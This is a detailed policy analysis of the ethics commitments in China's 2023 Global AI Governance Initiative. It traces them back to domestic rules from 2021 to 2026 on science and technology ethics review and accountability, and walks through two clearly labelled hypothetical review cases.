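# The ethics commitments in China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and the domestic rules behind them

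## What the Initiative asks for on ethics, and what the Reform Commission is

The Global AI Governance Initiative ("the Initiative") is a short set of Chinese proposals on how countries should develop and regulate artificial intelligence. Xi Jinping, China's president and the general secretary of its Communist Party, announced it on 18 October 2023. One of its eleven points asks countries to put ethics first and to set up ethics review and accountability mechanisms for AI. China was already building such a system at home. The Central Comprehensively Deepening Reform Commission ("the Reform Commission"), a Party body that Xi chairs, approved the policy underlying that system in December 2021.

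### Launch and status

Xi announced the Initiative in Beijing at the opening of the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for the countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. His speech, *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development* (Xi, 2023), listed eight steps to support Belt and Road cooperation. The fifth, on science and technology, included two sentences about the Initiative, neither of which mentioned ethics. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published the Initiative the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation.

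China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also summarized the Initiative that day, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The spokesperson called the contents "China's proposals" and listed "core components" that included a people-centered approach, equality between countries, risk testing and help for developing countries. The spokesperson did not list ethics review or accountability. A press summary is limited evidence, but ethics was clearly not what China chose to advertise first.

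The Initiative is not binding. The official English text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), introduces its points with "we would like to suggest the following" and has no provision for countries to sign or ratify it. China took it to the United Nations within days. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang (2023) sent the text to the Secretary-General "for your reference" and asked for its circulation as a General Assembly document. Circulation involves no vote and commits no member state.

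Several of the eleven points concern relations between states. Suppliers of AI should respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to and obey local law. All countries, whatever their size or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and China opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that hinder this. Other points, on the technology itself, call for risk-based testing, human control of AI, protection of personal data, and no discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender.

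In the last point, China backs "discussions" within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, but does not propose one. The UN has since opened a forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. At its first session in July 2026, China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, again wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026).

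### The ethics point, demand by demand

Ethics is the eighth of the Initiative's eleven points. It has three sentences in English and one long sentence in Chinese, and it contains seven demands.

**Principles and norms.** The Initiative asks countries to "establish and improve" ethical principles and norms for AI. This is most obviously aimed at governments, but the preamble also invites companies, research institutes, civil organisations and individuals to take part in governance, so an industry code might count. The ethics point doesn't specify which principles to adopt. Fairness and human control appear elsewhere in the Initiative and are natural candidates, but a country could adopt a quite different list and still claim to have done what China asked.

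The Initiative mentions **accountability mechanisms** in the same clause as the principles but doesn't describe them further. To build one, a legislature or regulator would have to decide who answers for a harmful system (the developer, the company that deploys it, or the official who approved it), to whom, and with what consequences. The Initiative specifies none of these, nor whether an injured person can complain or claim compensation.

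**Ethical guidelines** are presumably more practical than principles, something an engineer or reviewer could work from. Ministries, standards bodies and professional associations could write them. The Initiative does not explain how guidelines differ from the norms in the previous clause, or whether anyone must follow them.

**A review and regulatory system.** This is the most concrete of the seven demands because it requires institutions to review projects and a public authority to supervise the reviewers. In China, committees inside universities, hospitals, institutes and companies are mainly responsible for the reviews. The Initiative does not specify which projects need review, at what stage, whether the reviewers must be independent, or whether they can stop a project.

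The rest of the point is about AI ethics, but the review system is for "sci-tech" ethics. This translates *keji lunli*, "science and technology ethics", the Chinese policy term for the values and rules of conduct that research and technology development must follow. Read literally, China is asking other countries for a system that covers far more than AI.

Lawmakers would have to clarify the responsibilities and limits of power of "entities related to AI". The text can be read as including state agencies or as covering only developers and vendors. On the first reading, the requirement would apply to police forces and ministries that use AI, and would be one of the more demanding in the document. On the second, it would be ordinary product regulation.

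**Protection of groups' rights.** This commitment would require both governments and companies to act. It covers the rights and interests of groups but doesn't mention individuals. It names no specific group and includes no procedure for deciding between groups whose interests conflict.

**Timely response to ethical concerns.** The concerns may be "domestic and international", so this is the only one of the seven demands that extends beyond China. A foreign government or researcher worried about a Chinese AI system could cite it to Beijing, but China set no time limit for responding and named no office to receive such concerns.

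The ethics point sets no deadline or reporting duty, and no body checks whether anybody complies. By contrast, the fifth point, on testing, names "R&D entities" as the ones who must make AI explainable and keep it under human control. The ninth point asks for "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", which would let a government defend almost any arrangement it already has. Such vagueness is normal in a diplomatic text meant to win wide support, but it means that nobody could show a country to be in breach.

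The Chinese text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, is close to the English but not identical. These are the differences that matter most:

| English version | Chinese version | Closer translation of the Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| "we would like to suggest" | 我们倡议 | "we propose" (倡议 is also the word for "Initiative" in the title) |
| "put ethics first" | 伦理先行 | "ethics goes ahead", an order in time |
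| "legitimate rights and interests" | 合法权益 | "lawful rights and interests" |
| "various groups" | 各群体 | "each group" |
| "address" ethical concerns | 回应 | "respond to" |
| no equivalent, in the point on sovereignty | 接受他国法律管辖 | "accept the jurisdiction of other countries' laws" |

In the ethics point, the differences between the Chinese and English versions are subtle. To "address" a concern suggests acting on it, while a government can "respond" with only a statement. "Legitimate" is the usual official translation of a word that literally means "lawful", and lawful rights are those a country's own law already grants. The Chinese sentence also has no grammatical subject, so the "we" in "we should" appears only in the English.

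Only one difference between the Chinese and English texts has legal weight, and it is outside the ethics point. The Chinese text says that suppliers of AI to other countries should accept the jurisdiction of the host country's law as well as obey it. The English text omits the clause on jurisdiction, so those who received Zhang's letter at the UN did not see it.

### What the Reform Commission is

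The Initiative is foreign policy, while the domestic ethics system came through the Reform Commission, one of the central commissions that the Communist Party uses to direct ministries. Grünberg and Brussee, in *Xi's Control Room*, call these commissions "political supra-ministries". The Party set up the Reform Commission in 2013 as a "leading small group", a coordinating committee, to push through some sixty reforms, and made it a permanent commission in 2018. At least two dozen leaders of ministerial rank sit on it under Xi. In practice it outranks the State Council, China's cabinet.

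Each year the Reform Commission picks priorities and assigns the drafting to ministries and Party departments, which appear to report back as they go. Xi chairs the meeting where members "deliberate and pass" the finished draft, and he gives a speech on how officials should understand it.

Grünberg and Brussee, in *The Central Commission for Deepening Reform as Policy Accelerator*, found that a policy counts as in effect once the Reform Commission has passed it, unless it specifies otherwise. Yet the State Council or a ministry often takes weeks or months to formally issue the same policy, and strictly speaking a Party organ has no authority to make state law. By their count, over three quarters of the documents the Commission passes give general guidance or long-term plans, and the implementing agencies have to work out the details. Officials therefore learn from the approval what the leadership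 wants, and ministries start work on it, but a regulator does not gain the power to fine a company.

Sasaki (2023), in *Functions and significance of the central leading group for comprehensively deepening reforms*, is more sceptical about how much the Reform Commission contributes. He examined 190 policy documents from its first 23 meetings and concluded that its approval is largely a formality, since established ministries still write most of the drafts. His best evidence comes from economic policy, where the National Development and Reform Commission and the finance ministry dominate. Grünberg and Brussee also describe ministries doing the drafting, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. On either account, Xi's chairmanship is good evidence that the leadership backs a policy but does little to show who wrote it.

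### The decisions of 2019 and 2021

The first of the two relevant decisions came after He Jiankui, a scientist then at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 the birth of the world's first genome-edited babies. Hundreds of Chinese scientists condemned the experiment. In March 2019 a task force reported in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Recommendation for Establishing a National Bioethics Commission* (2019) that China needed a national bioethics commission under the State Council.

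On 24 July 2019 the Reform Commission approved a plan for a wider body, the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission ("the National Ethics Commission"). *习近平主持召开中央全面深化改革委员会第九次会议* (2019), the state news agency Xinhua's account of the meeting, lists the plan first among the eleven documents approved that day. It has one sentence of instructions on ethics, which are to improve the rules and governance mechanisms and to strengthen oversight.

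BioNews, a British news service on genetics, reported that the outcry over the babies prompted the plan. The timing makes this plausible, and *China approves ethics advisory group after CRISPR-babies scandal* (Jia, 2019) also pointed it out. But Zhai Xiaomei, a bioethicist who advised the health ministry, said in *Ethics body set to improve oversight of tech* (Wang, 2019) that there had "long been calls" for a top-level committee, because each government department had its own rules and projects were escaping oversight. The scandal probably determined the timing, but China wanted a single body for all of science because its rules were fragmented. Zhai was already naming AI, along with brain science, as a risky technology that such a body should watch. A month after the approval, the government had still not released details of how the body would work.

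The second decision came on 17 December 2021, when the Reform Commission approved guidelines on the ethical governance of science and technology. It approved four other documents that day, on the national market, government oversight, leading universities and private pensions. Xinhua's *Xi stresses building unified national market, enhancing government oversight* (2021) led with the national market, not the ethics guidelines.

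The longer Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平主持召开中央全面深化改革委员会第二十三次会议* (2021), has more on ethics. Xi called ethics a set of values that scientific and technological activity must follow, and listed five principles: human wellbeing, respect for the right to life, fairness, reasonable control of risk, and openness. The meeting called for ethics requirements to cover every field of innovation and the whole course of research. It also warned officials against turning too many questions about science into ethical ones, as the policy was meant to protect innovation as well as restrain it. The account never mentions AI in connection with ethics. The Reform Commission approved a policy for science in general, and AI came to be one of several fields under it.

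After the Reform Commission's approval, it took almost 22 months to produce a usable rulebook. The science ministry had put out a draft for comment in July 2021, five months before the meeting. The general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly published the final text, *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022), on 20 March 2022. Ten bodies, including the ministries of science, education and industry and a department of the Central Military Commission, issued detailed rules on ethics review on 8 October 2023. The notice that introduces these rules, China's Ministry of Science and Technology's *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023), records the consent of a different Party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission.

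China has not revised or withdrawn the Initiative since. Its foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning cited it as one of the country's main contributions in June 2026, in Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest* (2026). In November 2025, China (2025) submitted the full text, in both languages, to a panel of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development in Geneva. The ethics point was worded as it was in 2023, so it still stands as official policy. China also submitted the Shanghai Declaration of July 2024, from a conference it had hosted, which softens the request for ethics review by asking countries to set up such a system "in light of their national conditions".

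## How the Initiative's wording follows the policy approved in 2021

The Shanghai Declaration's phrase about "national conditions" comes from Chinese domestic policy. The *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* ("the 2022 Opinions"), which the Reform Commission approved in December 2021, list an ethics system that fits China's national conditions as one of five governance requirements. Much of the Initiative's ethics point also has a counterpart in the 2022 Opinions, and some of the Chinese wording is identical.

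### What the 2022 Opinions contain

The General Offices of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council, the staff offices through which the Party leadership and the cabinet send instructions, issued the 2022 Opinions to every region and department. They conceded in the preamble that China's existing arrangements were incomplete and uneven between fields, and could no longer keep up with its research. The five governance requirements tell officials how to run the new system:

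- Ethics first: concentrate on prevention, and apply ethics requirements throughout research and development.
- Compliance with laws and regulations, including faster work on legislation.
- Agile governance: watch for ethical risks and adjust the rules quickly as technology changes.
- National conditions: fit the system to China's stage of development, society and culture.
- Open cooperation: work with other countries, and contribute "Chinese wisdom and Chinese solutions" to global ethics governance.

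The five ethical principles, which apply to the research itself, are those Xi listed at the Reform Commission's meeting, but the published text is more specific. Respect for the right to life covers dignity, privacy, laboratory animals and participants' informed consent. Fairness means respecting religious and cultural differences and preventing discrimination between social groups. Researchers should control risk by guarding against misuse and against threats to public, biological and ecological security. Human wellbeing includes protecting the environment, and openness includes a mechanism for disclosing research that raises major or sensitive ethical issues.

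AI appears three times in the Opinions, always beside life science and medicine. Officials are to write ethics norms and guidelines for these fields, and to study legislation for them during the 2021–2025 plan. In the Chinese text, organisations working in these fields must also set up ethics committees if their research touches on ethically sensitive areas, a condition that would exempt many AI companies. In the English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, every organisation working on AI needs a committee.

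### From "Guiding Opinions" to "Opinions"

The policy began as the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2021), a draft for public comment. The issuers dropped the word "Guiding" from the final title. In a note to the English version, CSET's translator wrote that they had "downgraded it in authoritativeness" by doing so.

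The rank of the issuers suggests the opposite. A single department of the science ministry, responsible for supervision and "trust-building", wrote the draft. The central offices of the Party and the cabinet issued the final version after the Reform Commission approved it. Unlike a ministry department, these offices have the power to direct ministries and provincial Party committees.

The final text is stricter than the draft in some ways and more lenient in others. The draft proposed only to "explore" a public register of projects with major ethical risks, while the final text requires organisations to register high-risk work. The final text also adds expert re-review, in which a government department organises a panel to review high-risk projects a second time. But the draft allowed authorities to ban offenders permanently from government-funded research, and the final text allows only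 temporary bans. The final text also omits the draft's description of the National Ethics Commission as the "highest" body for advice, review and regulation in this field.

Later rule-makers have treated the 2022 Opinions as the foundation of the system. The newsletter Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) says they "established the top-level design", and the AI ethics review rules of 2026 cite them as a basis in their first article. A one-word change in the title is poor evidence that the policy lost authority, although the translator may have been right about the title's connotations. Neither version was law, and the 2022 Opinions anticipate that important ethics norms will later become laws and regulations.

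### The two texts compared

| Subject | 2022 Opinions | Initiative | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics first | 伦理先行, a governance requirement | 伦理先行, at the start of the ethics point | Identical term |
| Agile governance | 敏捷治理, a governance requirement | 敏捷治理, in the point on risk testing | Identical term |
| Review and oversight | 建立科技伦理审查和监管制度 ("establish a review and oversight system for science and technology ethics") | The same thirteen characters, in the ethics point | Identical phrase |
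| Guidelines | Norms and guidelines for life science, medicine, AI and other key fields | Guidelines for AI ethics | Same task, AI only |
| Responsibility | Clarify who reviews and who oversees | Clarify the responsibilities and limits of power of entities related to AI | Similar aim, different wording |
| Violations | Investigations and a list of penalties | "Accountability mechanisms" (问责机制) | One shared word, 问责 |

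The phrase about the review system is the best evidence in the table. It is long, and its wide scope is odd in a document about AI but normal in the 2022 Opinions, where the phrase is a section heading. The corresponding heading in the science ministry's draft was about improving the "regulatory system" and did not mention review, so the Initiative matches the policy as the central offices issued it, not the earlier draft.

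In the 2022 Opinions, "ethics first" means dealing with ethical problems at their source, before they cause harm. Lu (2024), a researcher at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, interprets the Initiative's ethics point similarly in *Chinese Wisdom in the Global AI Governance Initiative*. Lu argues that countries should write guidelines and assign responsibilities in advance, with review, supervision and accountability during and after a project.

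In the 2022 Opinions, "agile governance" refers to revising ethics rules quickly. The Initiative mentions the term alongside risk levels and testing, so there it also covers product safety.

The domestic policy is far more concrete about responsibility than the Initiative. The National Ethics Commission guides the system, ministries and local governments supervise their own sectors, and each organisation answers for its own research. The policy has no close counterpart to the Initiative's phrase about limits of power.

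The Initiative differs most from the 2022 Opinions on violations, where it refers to "accountability mechanisms" but gives none of the Opinions' detail. Under the Opinions, an organisation investigates its own staff first, and a higher authority investigates the organisation or its head. Possible penalties include stopping a project, recovering its funding, withdrawing honours and cancelling professional qualifications. Party members also face Party discipline, and suspected crimes are handled under criminal law. The Chinese text is milder than CSET's English translation, which omits the condition that organisations must hold people strictly to account "in serious cases" (情节严重).

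### What the Initiative leaves out

The Initiative omits some of the domestic policy, for obvious reasons. The 2022 Opinions place science under the Party's "centralized and unified leadership", which no foreign government could adopt. They also aim at "self-reliance" in science and technology, meaning less dependence on other countries. This aim would fit poorly in a document that encourages countries to share AI knowledge and open-source their technology.

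The other omissions are harder to explain by the Initiative's foreign audience, because any government could copy the missing provisions. The 2022 Opinions require organisations to give their ethics committees the conditions to work independently. They also call for the disclosure of sensitive research and the registration of high-risk projects, and they name penalties. Because the Initiative leaves these provisions out, a country could set up a committee that answers to the project's own managers and publishes nothing, and still claim to have the review system that China proposed.

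The Initiative's ethics commitments are brief partly because it covers eleven subjects in a few pages. But China had given foreign governments a more detailed version less than a year earlier.

### The position paper of November 2022

That version was the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022). According to Xinhua (2022), China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented it in Geneva on 16 November 2022 at a meeting of the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms.

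The position paper contains almost the whole ethics point of the Initiative. In the first sentence of its section on regulation, the paper tells governments to give priority to ethics and then makes five of the Initiative's seven demands, in the same order. The other two, guidelines for AI ethics and a review system for science and technology, are in the next sentence. The Initiative's text looks as though someone moved those two clauses into the middle of the first sentence. Like the Initiative, but unlike the 2022 Opinions, the position paper also pairs "agile governance" with "tiered and categorized management".

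Other passages of the position paper resemble the 2022 Opinions closely:

- Governments should build ethics systems that suit their national conditions, taking account of their stage of development and their "social and cultural characteristics". The last phrase is identical in the English versions of both documents.
- International research projects should meet the ethics requirements of every partner's country and pass review there. The 2022 Opinions have the same rule for all sciences, and the position paper narrows it to AI.
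- Governments should keep worst-case scenarios in mind and raise their awareness of risk. The 2022 Opinions pair risk awareness with a "bottom-line mindset", an official Chinese expression for preparing for the worst.

China described the position paper as "based on its own policies and practices", with reference to international experience. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a member of the national committee on AI governance, wrote in *China responsible on AI ethical governance* (Zeng, 2022) that the position paper "gets inspiration from" China's own experience. He then listed domestic documents, including the 2022 Opinions. Zeng was promoting the position paper and did not claim to have drafted it, but he was in a good position to know which policies mattered.

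In the position paper, China also asked governments to prepare compensation measures, to make developers strengthen ethics review of data collection and algorithms, and to guarantee the public's right to know and take part. China later left all three requests out of the Initiative's ethics point. It has not abandoned the position paper, however. The Chinese government (2025) cited it again in a working paper for the same arms treaty.

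### How strong the case for borrowing is

The order of events is consistent with the Initiative following earlier domestic policy. The 2022 Opinions came out in March 2022 and the position paper eight months later. In July 2023, Ambassador Zhang recommended ethics norms for AI to the UN Security Council and described what China had done at home (Zhang 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*). China's detailed domestic rules on ethics review came out ten days before the Initiative. In *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department lists the position paper and the Initiative as its two earliest documents on AI, which suggests that the same officials at least kept track of both.

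The 2021 policy also includes an instruction to contribute "Chinese solutions" (中国方案) to the global governance of ethics. Chinese diplomats use the same term for the Initiative, for example in *中国代表团在禁化武组织第107届执理会第10项议题“新兴技术”下的发言* (2024), a statement to the OPCW, the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. But Chinese officials routinely use the phrase for proposals of all kinds, so it is weak evidence of where a particular sentence came from. The instruction does show that exporting ideas about ethics was official policy.

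In *The global significance of the Global AI Governance Initiative*, the Chinese scholars Fei and Zhao (2024) wrote that the Initiative reflects China's experience with legislation, strategic planning and ethical norms, and also draws on work from other countries. They did not single out the 2022 Opinions.

The Initiative cites no domestic document, and some of its language may have come from other sources. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which member states adopted on 23 November 2021, came before both the Reform Commission's approval and the Initiative. Its principles include "responsibility and accountability" and "adaptive governance", which is close to agile governance. Such terms are now common, and the UN principles listed in *AI for Good*, a report from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, use the same two. Zeng called the position paper's values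 consistent with UNESCO's.

China cannot have taken "ethics first" or "agile governance" from UNESCO's final text, because the science ministry's draft of July 2021 already had both. UNESCO's recommendation is also an unlikely model for China's review system, since it deals with AI and the review system covers all of science.

A more serious complication is that the wording could have come from other Chinese documents. "Agile governance" was already one of eight principles in *新一代人工智能治理原则*, which the national committee on AI governance published in June 2019. The Initiative's first point repeats, almost word for word, that document's phrases that AI development should aim at humanity's common wellbeing and should take social security and respect for human rights and interests as its premise. The committee's ethical norms of September 2021, translated in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation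 Artificial Intelligence Released*, include "the strengthening of accountability" among their six basic requirements. So a drafter writing about accountability for AI had a closer domestic model than the 2022 Opinions.

Most likely, the position paper drew on the 2022 Opinions and earlier Chinese documents on AI, and the Initiative's ethics point came almost directly from the position paper. The link to the 2022 Opinions is strong enough to call borrowing for the review system, but weak for accountability.

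### A proposal to use the Initiative at home

Within weeks of the launch, a Chinese official proposed that the Initiative should in turn serve as "a guiding framework for the development of standards", according to SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China. The official was Gao Lin, director of the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau at the Cyberspace Administration of China, who spoke in early November 2023 at a standards week held by TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards.

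This could have practical effects, because a standard can define a word like "traceable" in terms an engineer can test. But Gao was only making a proposal, and it concerned the Initiative as a whole rather than its ethics point in particular. His other three suggestions were to give the Initiative a place in international cooperation, discuss it at major events, and promote it on various platforms. The state-run newspaper Global Times quoted him that month praising the Initiative as a sign of China's responsibility, so publicity was at least part of his job.

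## How ethics review and accountability work inside China

China had issued detailed rules on ethics review the month before Gao spoke. These rules, the trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews ("the 2023 Review Measures"), took effect on 1 December 2023. A second set, the trial Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services ("the 2026 AI Measures"), followed in spring 2026. The two sets specify who reviews an AI project, by what vote and how quickly, but they are much vaguer about the consequences for an organisation that ignores them.

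### The rules of 2023 and 2026

The 2023 Review Measures cover research on people and laboratory animals, as well as other work that may pose ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. The government wanted to clarify responsibilities and standardize procedures, according to Xinhua's *China unveils trial guideline on review of sci-tech ethics* (2023). *China to impose 'ethics reviews' on research covering humans, animals and AI* (Jiang, 2023) called them China's first regulations on how institutions should conduct such reviews, which is true of science as a whole, though medicine already had its own rules.

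The medical rules were stricter about voting than the 2023 Review Measures. Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin (2024), in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, explain that a medical project needed votes from more than half the whole committee. The Measures require votes from only two-thirds of the members present. On a committee of fifteen, a project once needed eight votes, but now four are enough if only five members attend. The change was meant to suit smaller institutions and new committees.

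The 2023 Review Measures also list seven kinds of research that need expert re-review. The 2026 AI Measures have their own list, which repeats three of the seven almost word for word:

- human–machine systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social awareness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks

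Ten bodies, including the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the central bank, issued the 2026 AI Measures. The Chinese text, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), is dated 20 March and took effect immediately, but the ministry did not announce it until 3 April, as Xinhua reported in *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The 2023 Review Measures apply where the 2026 Measures have no rule.

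The industry ministry published a draft in August 2025, available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The final version adds privacy to the review criteria. It also bars service centres, which review projects for other organisations, from doing both the first review and the re-review of the same project.

Two deletions from the draft weaken the final version. The draft required applicants to assess the risks of "misuse, and abuse" as well as intended use, but the final version mentions only the expected application. For a chatbot, misuse may well be the main risk. The draft also required records good enough to determine who was responsible when something went wrong. The final version still requires the records but omits that purpose.

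### A review step by step

1. **Application.** The head of the project applies to the organisation's ethics committee, or to a service centre if there is no suitable committee. The application describes the algorithm, data sources, testing, funding and expected users. It also includes a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a written promise to follow ethics rules.
2. **Choice of procedure.** Two members can handle a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, but if they disagree or object, it goes to a full meeting. In a public emergency, the committee should generally finish within 72 hours.
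3. **Meeting and vote.** The committee has at least seven members, and at least five must attend, including specialists in AI, ethics and law. Outside experts may advise but not vote. A decision needs two-thirds of those present.
4. **Decision.** Within 30 days of accepting the application, the committee approves the project, asks for changes and a new review, or refuses. It can take longer over complex cases. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal, but only to the same committee.
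5. **Expert re-review, for listed projects only.** After the first approval, the organisation applies to the provincial authorities, or to a ministry if it is a central state-owned company or institution. A panel of at least five experts responds within 30 days. Two-thirds of the whole panel must agree, and nobody may re-review a project from their own committee. The committee then makes the final decision on the basis of the panel's opinion.
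6. **Follow-up.** The committee checks on an approved project at least every 12 months, or every six months if it is on the list. It can suspend or end the project.

The committee size, the two-thirds votes and the rules for expert panels come from the 2023 Review Measures, available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). In the Chinese text of the 2026 AI Measures, the middle option in step four requires the committee to review the project again after the changes. Geopolitechs's translation, "approval after modification", is less strict.

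Committees judge AI projects on six criteria: human wellbeing, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceable responsibility and privacy. Some of these raise questions an engineer can answer, such as whether users can intervene in the system and whether its logs cover every stage. Others depend almost entirely on the committee's judgement, such as whether a project's risks are reasonable given its benefits, for which the rules set no threshold or scoring method.

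In November 2026, Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, made a similar complaint about science and technology ethics as a whole. According to Liu Yin (2026), in *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*, Jiang argued that the field lacks action rather than consensus, and that its principles are hard to apply without concrete criteria.

### Two invented cases

**A hospital system that goes through both reviews**

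Suppose a hospital develops a system that reads the brain scans of suspected stroke patients and decides, without waiting for a doctor, who should be treated first. Six members of the hospital's ethics committee meet and find two problems. All the training scans came from one hospital and included few very old patients, which is a fairness problem. Doctors can override the system, but the logs do not record when they do, which makes responsibility hard to trace. The committee asks for changes.

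Besides general principles, the committee can use guidelines on AI medical imaging that a branch of the National Ethics Commission published in August 2026. Liu Yin (2026) reported in *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步* that researchers should test an algorithm across different devices, hospitals and populations. The hospital adds scans from four other hospitals and fixes the logs. At the second meeting, five of the six members vote in favour; four were needed.

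Because the system is highly autonomous and affects patients' health, the project then goes to an expert panel. The panel examines whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, and can only approve or disapprove. Approval requires two-thirds of the votes, so at least four members of a five-person panel must vote in favour. If the panel approves the project, the hospital has 30 days to register it with the government, and the committee checks on it every six months. The two reviews could easily take more than two months.

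A company develops a chatbot that discusses the news with millions of users and adapts its arguments to each of them. The company's own committee reviews it first. Because the chatbot could sway public opinion, it is on the list and would normally go to an expert panel for a second review, but it may skip that step.

Article 26 of the 2026 AI Measures can allow some AI services to skip expert re-review. It applies to services that already need registration, filing or approval under other rules, including those on generative AI. If complying with ethics requirements is a condition of that approval or part of that regulation, re-review "may no longer be required", in Geopolitechs' translation. In its official explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), the industry ministry presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

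Filing exempts a project from re-review only if the filing also covers ethics. Article 26 does not specify who decides whether it does, or whether the filing authority has to apply the six criteria. A generous reading would let the company answer to the internet regulator, which also polices online speech, instead of to a panel that includes experts in ethics and law. The company's own committee would still have to review the chatbot. The six-monthly checks would apparently continue, since Article 26 exempts the project from re-review but does not remove it from the list.

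Geopolitechs also reports that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm. The 2026 AI Measures contain no such requirement, so if it exists, it comes from other rules or from regulators' practice.

The 2023 Review Measures have an exemption similar to the one for chatbots, and it applies to any listed research that needs government approval with ethics as a condition. If the hospital's system needed that kind of approval, it might not need the panel's review either.

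### Who answers for a violation

The first safeguard is a committee inside the organisation that wants the project to go ahead. The organisation provides the committee's staff, offices and funding, and must ensure its independence. The committee must include people from other organisations, but the rules do not specify how many. Geopolitechs compares the continuing oversight of AI projects with the regulation of medicines or medical research. Medical research is the better comparison, because hospital committees also review their own colleagues' studies, whereas a drug company does not appoint the body that approves its drug.

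Zhou and colleagues write that research institutions face tight deadlines for funding applications, and that their committees often stamp the paperwork without a real review. They also say that most organisations working on AI and other new technologies had not set up a committee, and that some deliberately avoided doing so. They thought it unrealistic to rely on researchers and institutions to report which of their projects were on the high-risk list. Their article is a commentary rather than a survey, and it came out two years before the 2026 AI Measures, but the newer rules still depend on organisations to declare their own listed projects.

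An organisation must register its committee on a national platform within 30 days of setting it up, and report to the government by 31 March each year on the committee's work and any listed projects. Ministries share what organisations register about AI. Committees have to publish their procedures, but neither set of rules requires them to publish their decisions. Anyone can report a suspected violation, but only the applicant can appeal against a decision, so a patient who thinks the stroke system should not have passed has no right to a new review.

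The 2023 Review Measures are fairly specific about what counts as a violation:

- obtaining approval by fraud, or falsifying review documents
- starting a project without the required review or re-review
- going beyond what the committee approved
- obstructing a review

Committee members can also be liable, for example if they help to falsify documents or neglect their duties. Offenders may have to pay for the damage they cause and may face criminal charges. Investigations work as they do under the 2022 Opinions, but if a private company has no higher authority, the provincial science department handles the case.

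Neither set of rules has its own scale of fines. Article 32 of the 2026 AI Measures refers to four laws, on cybersecurity, data security, personal information, and scientific and technological progress. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) also notes that the Measures have no separate penalties. The 2025 draft named only the law on scientific and technological progress, so the final version gives regulators more laws to apply. For instance, they could use the personal information law if a project misused patients' data. But the Measures don't specify what a company would have to pay if it skipped a review and harmed nobody.

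### Whether the rules reach the police

Neither set of rules mentions the police. The 2023 Review Measures make universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies responsible for reviews, though the list is left open by the phrase "among others". Neither the Ministry of Public Security nor the Ministry of State Security issued either set, although a committee of the Central Military Commission co-issued the 2023 rules. Those rules cover public universities and hospitals as well as companies, so the policy tracker AGORA understates their reach when its entry on the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) classes them as applying mainly to the private sector rather than the government. Still, they were clearly not written with government departments in mind.

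The rules also apply mainly to research and development. A company that develops face recognition software for a police force may need an ethics review, but the rules don't clearly require one from the police force that buys the software and decides whom to use it on.

The rules are less clear for a research institute that belongs to a security ministry. Read literally, the 2023 Review Measures say it should review its risky projects. But on national security, state secrets and "sensitive issues", they require only that organisations handle matters properly and according to law. They set out no procedure for this, though they don't grant an exemption either. Ministries can also write special rules for their own fields, which take precedence if they fit the spirit of the general ones. According to Zhou and colleagues, most small or secret research institutes had no ethics committee in 2024,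 even though their work could carry serious ethical risks.

The most defensible reading is that the rules cover some suppliers of police technology but put no clear duty on the police themselves.

### The pilot programme and other evidence of practice

The industry ministry launched a pilot programme in May 2026 to test the new rules. The ministry cited algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI as growing risks, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Provinces that host national AI industry zones each nominated one or two cities for the pilot, which ran from 1 June to 30 November.

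SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026) reports that the pilot was to produce more than five standards and a database of ethics risk cases. Provincial authorities had to carry out at least three expert reviews of high-risk projects, and the ministry checked progress every month. Regions that did well could expect publicity and preferential funding.

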